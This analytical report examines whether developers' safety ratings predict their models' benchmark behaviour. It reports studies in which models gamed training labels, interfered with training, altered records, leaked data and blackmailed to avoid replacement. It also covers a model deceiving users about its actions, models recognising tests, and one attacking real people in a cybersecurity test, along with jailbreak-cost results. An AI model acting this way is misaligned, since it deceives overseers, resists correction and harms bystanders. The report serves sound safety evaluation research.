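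Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google formed the top tier. Taken together, the differences between all 20 models were just significant (p = 0.04), but no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't establish that the order of companies is meaningless.

The statistical test was not very sensitive to differences between models, though. It compared those differences with the spread of each model's own ten scores, which is large mainly because some topics are harder than others. Models averaged 96% on misinformation and 24% on privacy and impersonation. Every model faced the same topics, so this variation in difficulty is no reason to doubt a difference between two models.

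A test that first removes each topic's average is more sensitive. Estimates from the published statistics put the ratio of variation between models to unexplained variation (F) at about 6.4 under this test, up from 1.68, and a gap of roughly 21 points between two models becomes statistically significant. The best and worst models were 34 points apart, so at least some of the differences are probably real.

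The scores also cluster by company. Eight companies had two or more models in the test, for a total of 18 models, and differences between companies account for over 90% of the variation in those models' average scores. Assigning these models to companies at random would give about 41%. Anthropic's two models were 0.2 points apart, Mistral's two were 0.6 apart, and OpenAI's three were within 2.4 points of each other.

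OpenAI's models scored much alike in Contreras's test despite differing in capability. GPT-4.1 Nano scored only 0.2 points below GPT-4.1, but on GPQA, one of the knowledge exams Wang and colleagues used, Nano got 50% and GPT-4.1 got 66%. Capability therefore can't explain their similar scores, which more likely came from similar post-training at OpenAI. Capability could still explain part of the gap between companies, since Contreras did not adjust for it.

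### Whether the order matches the ratings

Three of these tests rank companies in an order that overlaps with the practice scores calculated from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) Summer 2026 grades. The Contreras ranking uses each company's best-scoring model.

| Test | Companies, safest first | Rank correlation with practice score |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnjakovic (everyday conduct) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Google, Meta | 0.70 |
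| Contreras (ten policies) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek | 0.81 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (cost of a jailbreak) | Anthropic and OpenAI tied, Google, xAI | 0.95 |

All three tests match the ratings on Anthropic and OpenAI. The correlation for Contreras is just above 0.79, the threshold for significance with seven companies. The other two tests cover too few companies for correlations of this size to be significant.

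Contreras tested the models in May and June 2025, a year before the Summer 2026 grades. The Winter 2025 edition, which is closer in time, ranked five companies in the same order as the test: Anthropic first, then OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would match one time in 120. Mistral, which was not in that edition, is the main exception to the agreement between the newer grades and the test results.

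The same test is a better check of SaferAI's scores than FLI's benchmark tables because it also includes comparable results for Amazon and Cohere. Across seven companies, SaferAI's safety framework scores have a correlation of 0.64 with the score of each company's best model and 0.75 with each company's average. Neither correlation is statistically significant. Cohere ranks last in both SaferAI's scores and the test, as expected if the ratings are useful. Amazon's framework received the median score, 18%, but its Nova Premier model came third of the 20 tested.

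The security leaderboard has the widest gap between companies. FAR.AI estimated that a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area would cost $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that withstood its attacks, it estimated a cost above $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5.

The leaderboard had only one model from each of the four companies, so it can't show whether Grok 4.5 is typical of xAI's models or unusually weak. But a gap that large is unlikely to be measurement error, and it matters to a buyer whatever the cause.

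### Audits of misaligned behaviour

A model that refuses harmful requests may still misbehave when nobody has asked for harm. Several audits test for this by giving a model a job, some tools and an opportunity to misbehave.

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates such tests. One AI model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and another judges how the tested model behaves. When Anthropic first released the tool, it reported that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. On sycophancy, however, its older Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models, scoring about 0.037 against 0.007 for Sonnet 4.5 (higher is worse), so the best model and one of the worst came from the same company.

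Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model in 181 scenarios with each of two AI auditors, and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the resulting 362 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by taking an action nobody had requested and then misdescribing it.

That result again fits the ratings at the top. But Anthropic built the tool and wrote many of the scenarios. Using judges from three companies guards against bias only in the scoring. Outputs from recent Claude models also include suspicions of being tested more often than outputs from Gemini models, which may make the Claude models look better than they are.

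Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's research blog, is less flattering to Claude. The researchers built four fictional situations:

- A founder asks an agent to tidy company files, and the agent can alter records that show a suspicious payment to him.
- A research agent objects to an approved training run and can interfere with it without permission.
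- A model grades conversations in which Claude refused an order, and the prompt says that an accurate label will train future models not to refuse. The model can give a false label instead.
- An agent believes its company is misreporting a safety result and can leak confidential information.

The next table gives results for five of the flagship models in FLI's benchmark tables. The false-label figures are percentages of 90 gradings, and the other figures are the number of runs, out of 20, in which the model did the harmful thing.

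| Company and model | Altered records | Interfered with training | Gave a false label | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 83.3% | 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 13 | 7 | 11.1% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | 1.1% | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 | 19 | 3 | no figure | 0 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 8 | 12.2% | 1 |
| **Rank correlation of practice score with safer behaviour** | **0.90** | **0.50** | **−0.40** | **−0.32** |

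Ranking these models by their developers' practice scores gives almost the same order as ranking them by how rarely they altered records to hide fraud. For false labels, the correlation is moderately negative because the model from the top-rated company did worst. The correlation for interference, in the second column, is uncertain because Lynch and colleagues describe Grok's rate as the lowest of all but give a lower figure for Claude Opus 4.7. If Grok's rate was the lowest, the correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.20.

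The researchers caution against reading these results as a ranking. They searched for situations in which particular models misbehaved and then refined those situations, so a model can look good because nobody found the situations in which it misbehaves. Twenty runs are also too few to distinguish models with similar rates. The leak column, in particular, is based on five leaks in 100 runs.

The clearest difference between companies was how often their models gave false labels. Five Claude models did so in 62% to 86% of cases, and no other company's model exceeded 15%. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, so that the false label would now discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74% to 3%, so it was evidently choosing labels for their effect on training. The conversations involved mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, which Claude models tend to treat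 as moral issues. Conversations about other values might have led a different company's models to give false labels.

Other behaviours varied widely among models from the same company. Gemini 3 Flash altered the records in 13 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none, a spread that covers most of the range across all companies. For interference with training, differences between companies account for about a third of the variation among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Assigning the company names to models at random would give a quarter.

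The same model can rank as the safest on one test and the least safe on another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), Grok 4.20 was the least safe of 12 models on harmful tasks and the safest against hidden instructions.

The best-known result against the ratings comes from 2025, when Anthropic's researchers put models in a scenario where they faced replacement and had just two real options, to accept it or to blackmail an engineer. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The models' safety ranking on this test has a correlation of −0.74 with their developers' Summer 2026 practice scores, so the better-rated companies tended to have models that blackmailed more often.

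The 2025 blackmail result deserves less weight than it has received. It came from a single contrived scenario, and all five models blackmailed in most runs, so it mainly showed a problem across the whole industry. By 2026 the order of the companies looked quite different. When Wang and colleagues tested for blackmail and leaks, Anthropic's models came near the best possible score, while Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions. Lynch and colleagues mention that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Still, the 2025 result shows that a company can lead the ratings while its flagship model has a serious fault that the ratings don't reflect.

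### What the developer effect leaves open

The developer effect means that something about a company influences how safely its models behave. The safety ratings explain this effect only if the influence comes from the practices they grade.

Differences between companies' models can have several causes. Bosnjakovic lists training data, architecture, post-training and system settings, and says the study can't separate them. Contreras suggests a different reason for each of three companies in the top tier: Anthropic's focus on safety, OpenAI's feedback from a very large number of users, and Google's lessons from public embarrassments. Of these, only Anthropic's focus on safety is close to what FLI grades. If Contreras is right about OpenAI, its models are safer partly because it has so many users, and a competitor couldn't get the same benefit by copying its policies.

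Open weights could also explain some of the effect, because developers that release them tend to have low practice scores. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of behaviour under pressure, closed models scored 0.65 points higher on average than open ones on a five-point scale. The best and worst models were 1.74 points apart.

The security leaderboard partly supports the view that companies' own decisions matter. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack, and that other developers already use defences against each type. If so, the weaker models lack protections their developers could have added. That would link the developer effect to safety work, though not necessarily to the policies and disclosures that make up much of a rating.

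The 33 models behind the developer effect come from only seven companies. Safety ratings apply to companies, so the sample size for testing whether ratings predict behaviour is seven. Testing more models from the same companies won't settle that question: ten more Claude models would improve the estimate of Anthropic's average but add almost no evidence on whether ratings predict behaviour.

Companies that break the usual pattern are more informative than those that fit it, and the most informative is Mistral, which ties with DeepSeek for the lowest practice score. Its models don't do badly on everything, as they should if the practices that FLI grades were the main cause of safe behaviour in general. Mistral Large scored 0.09 out of 1 in the jailbreak test of Wang and colleagues, the lowest of all 41 models. But on Bosnjakovic's measures of everyday conduct, Mistral did better than Google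 and Meta, and it had the best result of the five companies on three of the 14 measures. One company is weak evidence, but this fits FLI's own tables, where practice scores correlate more closely with resistance to attack than with most other behaviour.

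## How well safety benchmarks measure safety

Safety benchmarks often rank the same models in different orders, even when they are meant to measure the same thing. A weak link between companies' ratings and their models' scores may therefore result from flaws in the scores. Noise usually makes a real link look weaker, and scores that bunch at the top of the scale can do the same. Models that recognise a test can make the link look stronger or weaker, depending on which companies' models do so and how they react.

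### Agreement between benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning or refusal, and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. On four of these, the best models barely differed from the median model, and the other four seemed to penalise answers in the wrong format.

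Capability benchmarks that test the same concept ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed just as well, so they may all measure one general ability. Safety benchmarks were much less consistent. Correlations within three groups (refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content) varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

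The scoring method accounts for some of this. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did. When the researchers grouped the formats only by whether an AI judge did the scoring, measuring the same concept no longer predicted agreement. HELM Safety includes both kinds of benchmark, since an AI judge scores all of its benchmarks except BBQ.

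Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score also resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A model can wrongly pick the man as the stronger of two gym-goers because it is prejudiced, or because it fails to recognize that the passage doesn't include the answer. This is another way capability can be mistaken for safety, a problem Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

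The four sets of benchmarks in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) Summer 2026 tables agree better than that. Across the eight flagship models, correlations between pairs of sets range from 0.47 (HELM Safety and AIR-Bench) to 0.77 and average 0.67. The practice score's correlations with the same four sets average about 0.6. The ratings therefore match the benchmarks nearly as well as the benchmarks match each other, and it would be unreasonable to expect much more. Mistral comes last on all four sets, which raises all these correlations. Without Mistral, the two averages fall to 0.49 and 0.43 but remain close.

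### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, treats each answer as evidence about both the test-taker and the question. In the common two-parameter version, the chance that a model with ability θ passes a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, a model with ability 0 passes 12% of the time and a model with ability 2 passes 88%. If *a* were 0.5, those chances would be 38% and 62%, and a tester would learn much less from the question. "Ability" on a safety test means a tendency to give the answer that the test rewards, which may simply be a refusal.

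In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. Among the 134 models with complete results, a single underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | How answers are scored | Factor |
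|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
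| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that may be harmful | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, so a company could lead on one and trail on the other. Refusal strictness and contextual harm were related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.65.

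The names of the factors may be somewhat misleading. Do-Not-Answer, for example, tests refusals but is grouped under truthfulness. The groups also match the scoring methods closely, since all four benchmarks in the first group use AI judges and both in the last group match set phrases. Given what Desai and colleagues found about scoring formats, part of this structure may come from the scoring rather than the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their labels summaries of a pattern. They consider it robust that there are at least two factors, which is enough to rule out a single scale of safety.

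Averages across these safety benchmarks are also hard to interpret. The eight benchmarks have an average correlation of only 0.10 with each other, and a model that does well on the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark tends to do badly on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.56). An average over such tests therefore depends heavily on how many of each kind the designer included.

### GLM 5.1 and refusal strictness

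Z.ai's GLM 5.1 shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. It has the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight flagships, 0.94, but the lowest on XSTest, which penalises over-refusal. Its XSTest score is 0.46, and the next lowest is Gemini's 0.75. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse relationship between scores on refusal and over-refusal tests across their models, so a very strict model would be expected to score this way. A school that chose GLM 5.1 for its AIR-Bench result might find that the model refused many harmless questions.

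Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though. A strict model should refuse blunt requests for dangerous help, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives GLM 5.1 only 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, the lowest of the eight, and 0.80 on HarmBench. These scores are odd for a model that refuses 94% of AIR-Bench's requests. The model may be strict about some topics and lax about others, or one of the runs may have gone wrong, as Gemini's BBQ run probably did.

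Averaging each model's AIR-Bench and XSTest scores is a simple way to credit both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Z.ai then drops from first to seventh, and the correlation with practice scores rises from 0.30 to 0.64. The correlation for AIR-Bench alone is therefore weak largely because the benchmark counts every refusal as a success. The equal weights are arbitrary, however, since a school might care much more about over-refusal than a government worried about weapons would.

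Such an average also has a drawback. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18 as they stand, and 0.78 if OR-Bench-Hard's over-refusal score is reversed so that all three measure strictness. Leaving it unreversed makes sense for someone who wants to know how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. But strictness, which is most of what the tests have in common, then cancels out in the average, and what remains is harder to measure accurately.

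### What noise does to a correlation

Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Its size depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences and not noise. One way to estimate reliability is to measure everything twice and correlate the results. The formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of scores).

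Suppose the true correlation between companies' practices and their models' safety is 0.8, the ratings have a reliability of 0.7 and the benchmark scores have a reliability of 0.4. The observed correlation is then

0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.42.

An analyst who saw a correlation of 0.42 across eight companies, below the 0.74 needed for significance, would probably conclude that the ratings were of little use, even though the real link was strong.

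Outsiders cannot calculate the reliability of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) ratings because its reviewers' grades are confidential, but they can roughly check the scores by comparing editions. Seven companies have AIR-Bench results in both the November 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, and their rankings in the two editions have a correlation of 0.51. The differences reflect changes in the companies' models as well as any measurement error. But someone who relies on a company's grade wants it to hold for the next model too, so for that purpose the changes between models count as noise.

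If the scores have a reliability of 0.51 and the grades 0.7, the observed AIR-Bench correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.50. The correction doesn't make the estimate more certain. With eight companies, the 95% interval around 0.30 runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, and applying the same correction pushes its upper end past 1, the highest value a correlation can take.

Measurement noise is also a poor explanation for the biggest gap in the FLI data, between the correlations of 0.92 for Agent Red Teaming and 0.36 for MASK, the test of lying under pressure. For noise alone to explain the gap, MASK's reliability would have to be about 15% of Agent Red Teaming's, because (0.36/0.92)² ≈ 0.15. Chance in a sample of eight and a real difference between the two behaviours are both more likely explanations.

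### Bad tests or several kinds of safety

Low agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs of health that need not go together. A doctor would not discard one of the five because it correlated poorly with the rest. Safety may be similar. Refusing to help build a bomb, resisting hidden instructions and telling the truth under pressure are different behaviours, and developers may have to train for each separately.

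Repeating each benchmark can distinguish between these explanations. If a benchmark ranks the models differently each time, the problem is noise. If each benchmark gives a stable ranking but the rankings differ, the benchmarks are probably measuring different things.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on a model's earlier answers, were enough to reproduce the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. So few questions could not do that if the answers were mostly noise. TruthfulQA seems less dependable. When the researchers repeated the test, the score changed on about 25% of its questions for the typical model, compared with 2.8% for Do-Not-Answer.

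Individual answers vary a good deal. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 Instant 401 questions from BBQ and another safety benchmark, asking each one three times under each of four conditions. Up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers under some conditions. Most of this variation cancels out over hundreds of questions, so it affects a model's ranking less than it affects a user who asks a single question.

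A good refusal benchmark therefore probably has a reliability above 0.4 as a measure of how one model handles the kind of requests it tests. Its reliability could easily be as low as 0.4 as a measure of how safe a company's models are in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports this by citing recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as privacy, consistently made others worse. The audit of agent benchmarks, in which Grok 4.20 came last on one test and first on another, is also consistent with a low reliability for general safety.

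If safety has several parts, correcting the AIR-Bench or MASK correlation upwards would be a mistake, because a weak correlation with one part may be accurate. It is better to report each kind of behaviour separately.

### Scores near the ceiling

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to separate the best performers. On HELM Safety, the models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 out of 1. Differences this small could come from how the test was run. Encarnación and colleagues found that switching from OpenAI's programming interface to the ChatGPT website changed accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, and that turning on web search lowered it by up to 8 points.

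Yet Alibaba's first place, though narrow, lowers the rank correlation considerably. Treating the top three as tied raises the correlation with practice scores from 0.72 to 0.84, which is above the threshold for significance. Without the suspect BBQ results, the same change raises it from 0.53 to 0.64. It is not obvious whether the three should be treated as tied, and it is uncomfortable that the link's significance depends on a difference of 0.02 between three very good scores.

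Three of the five HELM Safety tests no longer separate the leading models well. Desai and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if the best model was less than 0.05 ahead of the median one. Among the eight flagships, that gap is 0.02 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.03 on both XSTest and the replayed Anthropic conversations. BBQ is probably faulty, which leaves only HarmBench to rank the better models. XSTest still separates GLM 5.1, at the bottom of the scale, from the other models.

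The results were similar six months earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, every model scored at least 0.92 on four of the five tests, while HarmBench scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.98. The models therefore ranked in almost the same order on the HELM Safety average as on HarmBench. The average was in effect a measure of refusals on one test, not a broad measure of chatbot safety.

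Many other benchmarks have this problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.98 is really better than 0.96.

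Models' scores can spread out again under harder conditions. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on MLCommons's chat benchmark in ordinary use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks. A wider spread may partly explain why practice scores correlate so well with results on Agent Red Teaming, where attackers' success rates range from 41.5% to 90.9%.

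### Models that recognise a test

All these problems arise even if a model behaves the same in a test as in ordinary use, which is increasingly doubtful. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

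A model can consider whether it is being tested without letting that affect what it does. For the same model, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read its internal states to see whether a belief that it was being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

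The size of the possible bias is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of ordinary situations and a smaller share *p* of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of its tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*.

Suppose two models both misbehave 20% of the time in ordinary use and 5% of the time when they recognise a test. If the first recognises 80% of its tests and the second recognises 20%, their measured rates of misbehaviour will be 8% and 17%. The first will look about twice as safe, even though the two are equally safe in ordinary use.

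If models from the better-rated companies recognise tests more often, and behave better when they do, the comparison exaggerates how well ratings predict behaviour. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic has the best practice score, and in the Petri audits its recent models were more likely than Gemini models to say they suspected a test. Recognition also tends to grow with capability, as cheema notes, and the three top-rated companies make the three most capable flagships. But part of the difference may only reflect which developers check their models for test awareness, since those that don't check have none to report. Correcting the comparison would require recognition rates for all eight flagships, measured the same way.

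Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. When believing it is being tested makes a model less restrained, the test makes it look less safe than it is. This bias most disadvantages the companies whose models recognise tests most often.

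The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because the model had poor grounds for thinking so. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model recognises the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

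The bias probably varies between benchmarks. It should matter little for a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, which a model ought to refuse whether or not it suspects a test. Agent Red Teaming may also be little affected, since users would want an agent to be suspicious of planted instructions. Tests such as MASK are more vulnerable because they rely on a model lying when it thinks the lie will go undetected. If the top-rated companies' models scored better on such tests because they recognized them, the true link between ratings and honesty is even weaker than 0.36.

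Item response theory can help detect some models that act more cautiously because they are being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated, then looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. This caught at least 80% of cases when the models were cautious only about certain topics or after a trigger phrase. When they were cautious throughout, it caught about 20% under two of the three wordings of the instruction and 70% under the third. Adding a comparison with each model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94%, but that requires results from tests that didn't change the model's behaviour, which don't exist if the model has recognised every test since its release.

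## What happens when one developer's rating or training changes

Comparing a company with its own past removes much of what confounds comparisons between companies, because traits such as its size and home country change little from year to year. If good ratings predict safe models, a company whose rating improves should usually release safer models. Over the four editions of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) index, ratings and benchmark scores have moved in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions. Experiments on training give clearer evidence of what makes a model safer, but FLI and SaferAI hardly grade the training methods these experiments test.

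### Ratings and refusals over four editions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has changed its index a good deal since it began. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) used 42 indicators, including one on carbon offsets, and deducted a grade step from companies that ignored its survey. Only four reviewers have served on all four panels.

The benchmarks also changed. Only TrustLLM and AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses risky requests, appear in every edition, and the TrustLLM scores in the first two editions aren't comparable. All six companies' TrustLLM totals fell from the first edition to the second, five of them by more than 0.1, and the fairness score of xAI's model fell from 0.89 to 0.38. A new version of the test is a more likely cause than six companies making worse models at once.

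That leaves AIR-Bench. The table gives each company's overall FLI score, with its AIR-Bench score in brackets.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (0.93) | 2.64 (0.82) | 2.67 (0.90) | 2.66 (0.86) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (0.63) | 2.10 (0.85) | 2.31 (0.93) | 2.28 (0.93) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (0.82) | 1.76 (0.74) | 2.08 (0.74) | 2.01 (0.77) |
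| Meta | 0.65 (0.59) | 1.06 (0.69) | 1.10 (0.71) | 1.32 (no result) |
| xAI | 0.75 (no result) | 1.23 (0.51) | 1.17 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.77) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (no result) | 0.62 (no result) | 1.12 (0.55) | 0.88 (0.94) |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0.37 (0.53) | 1.02 (0.48) | 0.47 (0.78) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | not rated | 0.98 (0.79) | 0.87 (0.86) |
| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

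In 13 cases, a company's new model got a different AIR-Bench score from its predecessor. The company's rating moved in the same direction as the score in six of them, about what chance would give. Two of the six are Anthropic's last two cases, where the rating moved by 0.03 and 0.01.

Small changes in AIR-Bench scores don't mean much either. Both 2025 editions list Llama 4 Maverick as Meta's model, with identical scores in all four risk categories, yet the average went from 0.69 to 0.71.

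OpenAI provides the strongest evidence that the ratings predict model behavior. Its score rose from 1.32 to 2.10 between the first two editions, while its AIR-Bench result rose from 0.63 to 0.85. But about half of the rise in its rating came from the domain that covers transparency, and its Risk Assessment grade stayed at C. OpenAI had declined to take part in the first edition. By the second, it had completed the survey and published its whistleblowing policy, neither of which trains a model to refuse harmful requests.

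OpenAI's models could also differ greatly while the company's rating stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) includes a test in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran automated jailbreaks on 50 harmful requests. The attacks worked 86% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% of the time on o1-preview, a larger gap than most differences between companies' ratings would suggest. Both were current OpenAI models when FLI graded the company in 2024.

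Meta's rating has risen in every edition. The first rise coincided with a better AIR-Bench score, as Llama 4 replaced Llama 3.1. The latest moved Meta from sixth place to fourth, but there are no benchmark results to compare it with.

The evidence from xAI can be cited for or against the ratings, depending on the test. xAI's rating fell from 1.17 to 0.65 in the latest edition, partly because of its grades for governance and information sharing, and for the first time it did not return FLI's survey. Its score on HarmBench, which tests plain harmful requests, improved from 0.40 to 0.91 even as its rating fell. But attacks on its model in Agent Red Teaming succeeded 90% of the time, up from 65%, and the model lied more often under pressure.

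### Lower grades and better scores in 2026

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tests first appeared in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), so they allow one comparison over time. The seven companies with results in both that edition and the next all got a lower FLI rating and a safer CAIS average in 2026.

| Company | Change in FLI score | Change in CAIS average (negative is safer) | Same, without miscalibration and Machiavelli |
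|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −0.01 | −4.0 | +7.4 |
| OpenAI | −0.03 | −9.5 | −6.2 |
| Google DeepMind | −0.07 | −10.1 | −2.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud (no Agent Red Teaming) | −0.11 | −11.8 | −4.8 |
| Z.ai | −0.24 | −10.8 | −8.2 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −7.9 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | −2.7 | +0.4 |

A change of reviewers could account for the smallest falls in ratings. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. If the two who left had graded 0.2 points higher than the other six, their departure alone would have lowered the average by 0.05. Their departure could explain xAI's fall only if they had graded it about two points higher than the others, which is hard to believe.

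FLI also added two indicators in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, but both belong to the Current Harms domain. The average of the other five domains still fell for six of the seven companies, and at best stood still for Anthropic. (This assumes that FLI rounds domain grades down. It did so in 2024, when it printed the numbers and a governance score of 0.57 became an F.)

The improvement on the CAIS tests is narrower than it looks. Every company improved on miscalibration and on Machiavelli, which tests deception in text games, but better calibration on a very hard exam may only show that the models know more. Anthropic's average on the remaining tests got worse by 7.4 points. Its new flagship lied in 17.1% of the MASK tests, compared with 3.9% for the old one, but FLI was comparing a mid-sized Sonnet model with a larger Opus one.

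Since the whole industry moved in one direction, it is more useful to compare companies with each other. The companies whose ratings held up best were not, on the whole, the ones whose results improved most. The rank correlation between the change in rating and the change in results is 0.14 for the full CAIS average and zero without the two tests. The zero is largely due to Anthropic, whose rating held steady while its results got worse. Without Anthropic, the correlation is 0.6, though with only six companies.

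On AIR-Bench the relationship is strongly negative (−0.86), so refusal rates rose most at the companies whose ratings fell most. This doesn't show that dropping precautions makes models safer. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose ratings were the most stable, had little room to improve because their models already refused at least 90% of the requests in late 2025. DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai had much more room.

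### SaferAI's scores and unannounced revisions

SaferAI's scores fit the benchmarks better over one short period. Between October 2024 and July 2025, SaferAI lowered its scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not for OpenAI and Meta. Semafor reported that Google's score was twice Meta's in the first round and that Meta later overtook Google. Over roughly the same months, AIR-Bench results fell for Anthropic and Google and rose for OpenAI and Meta. If SaferAI had chosen at random which two of the four companies' scores to lower, it would have picked the two with falling results one time in six.

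The match may well be a coincidence. SaferAI stopped counting model cards and research papers between the two rounds, although Semafor describes them as the same analysis. Dropping those sources could lower a company's score even if its safety practices hadn't weakened. The AIR-Bench results are also ambiguous, since a drop in refusals can mean that a model is refusing fewer harmless requests.

Scores can also change when the policy and the basic method stay the same. SaferAI gave Anthropic's May 2025 policy 36%, according to FLI's July 2025 edition, while Stelling and colleagues gave the same policy 34%.

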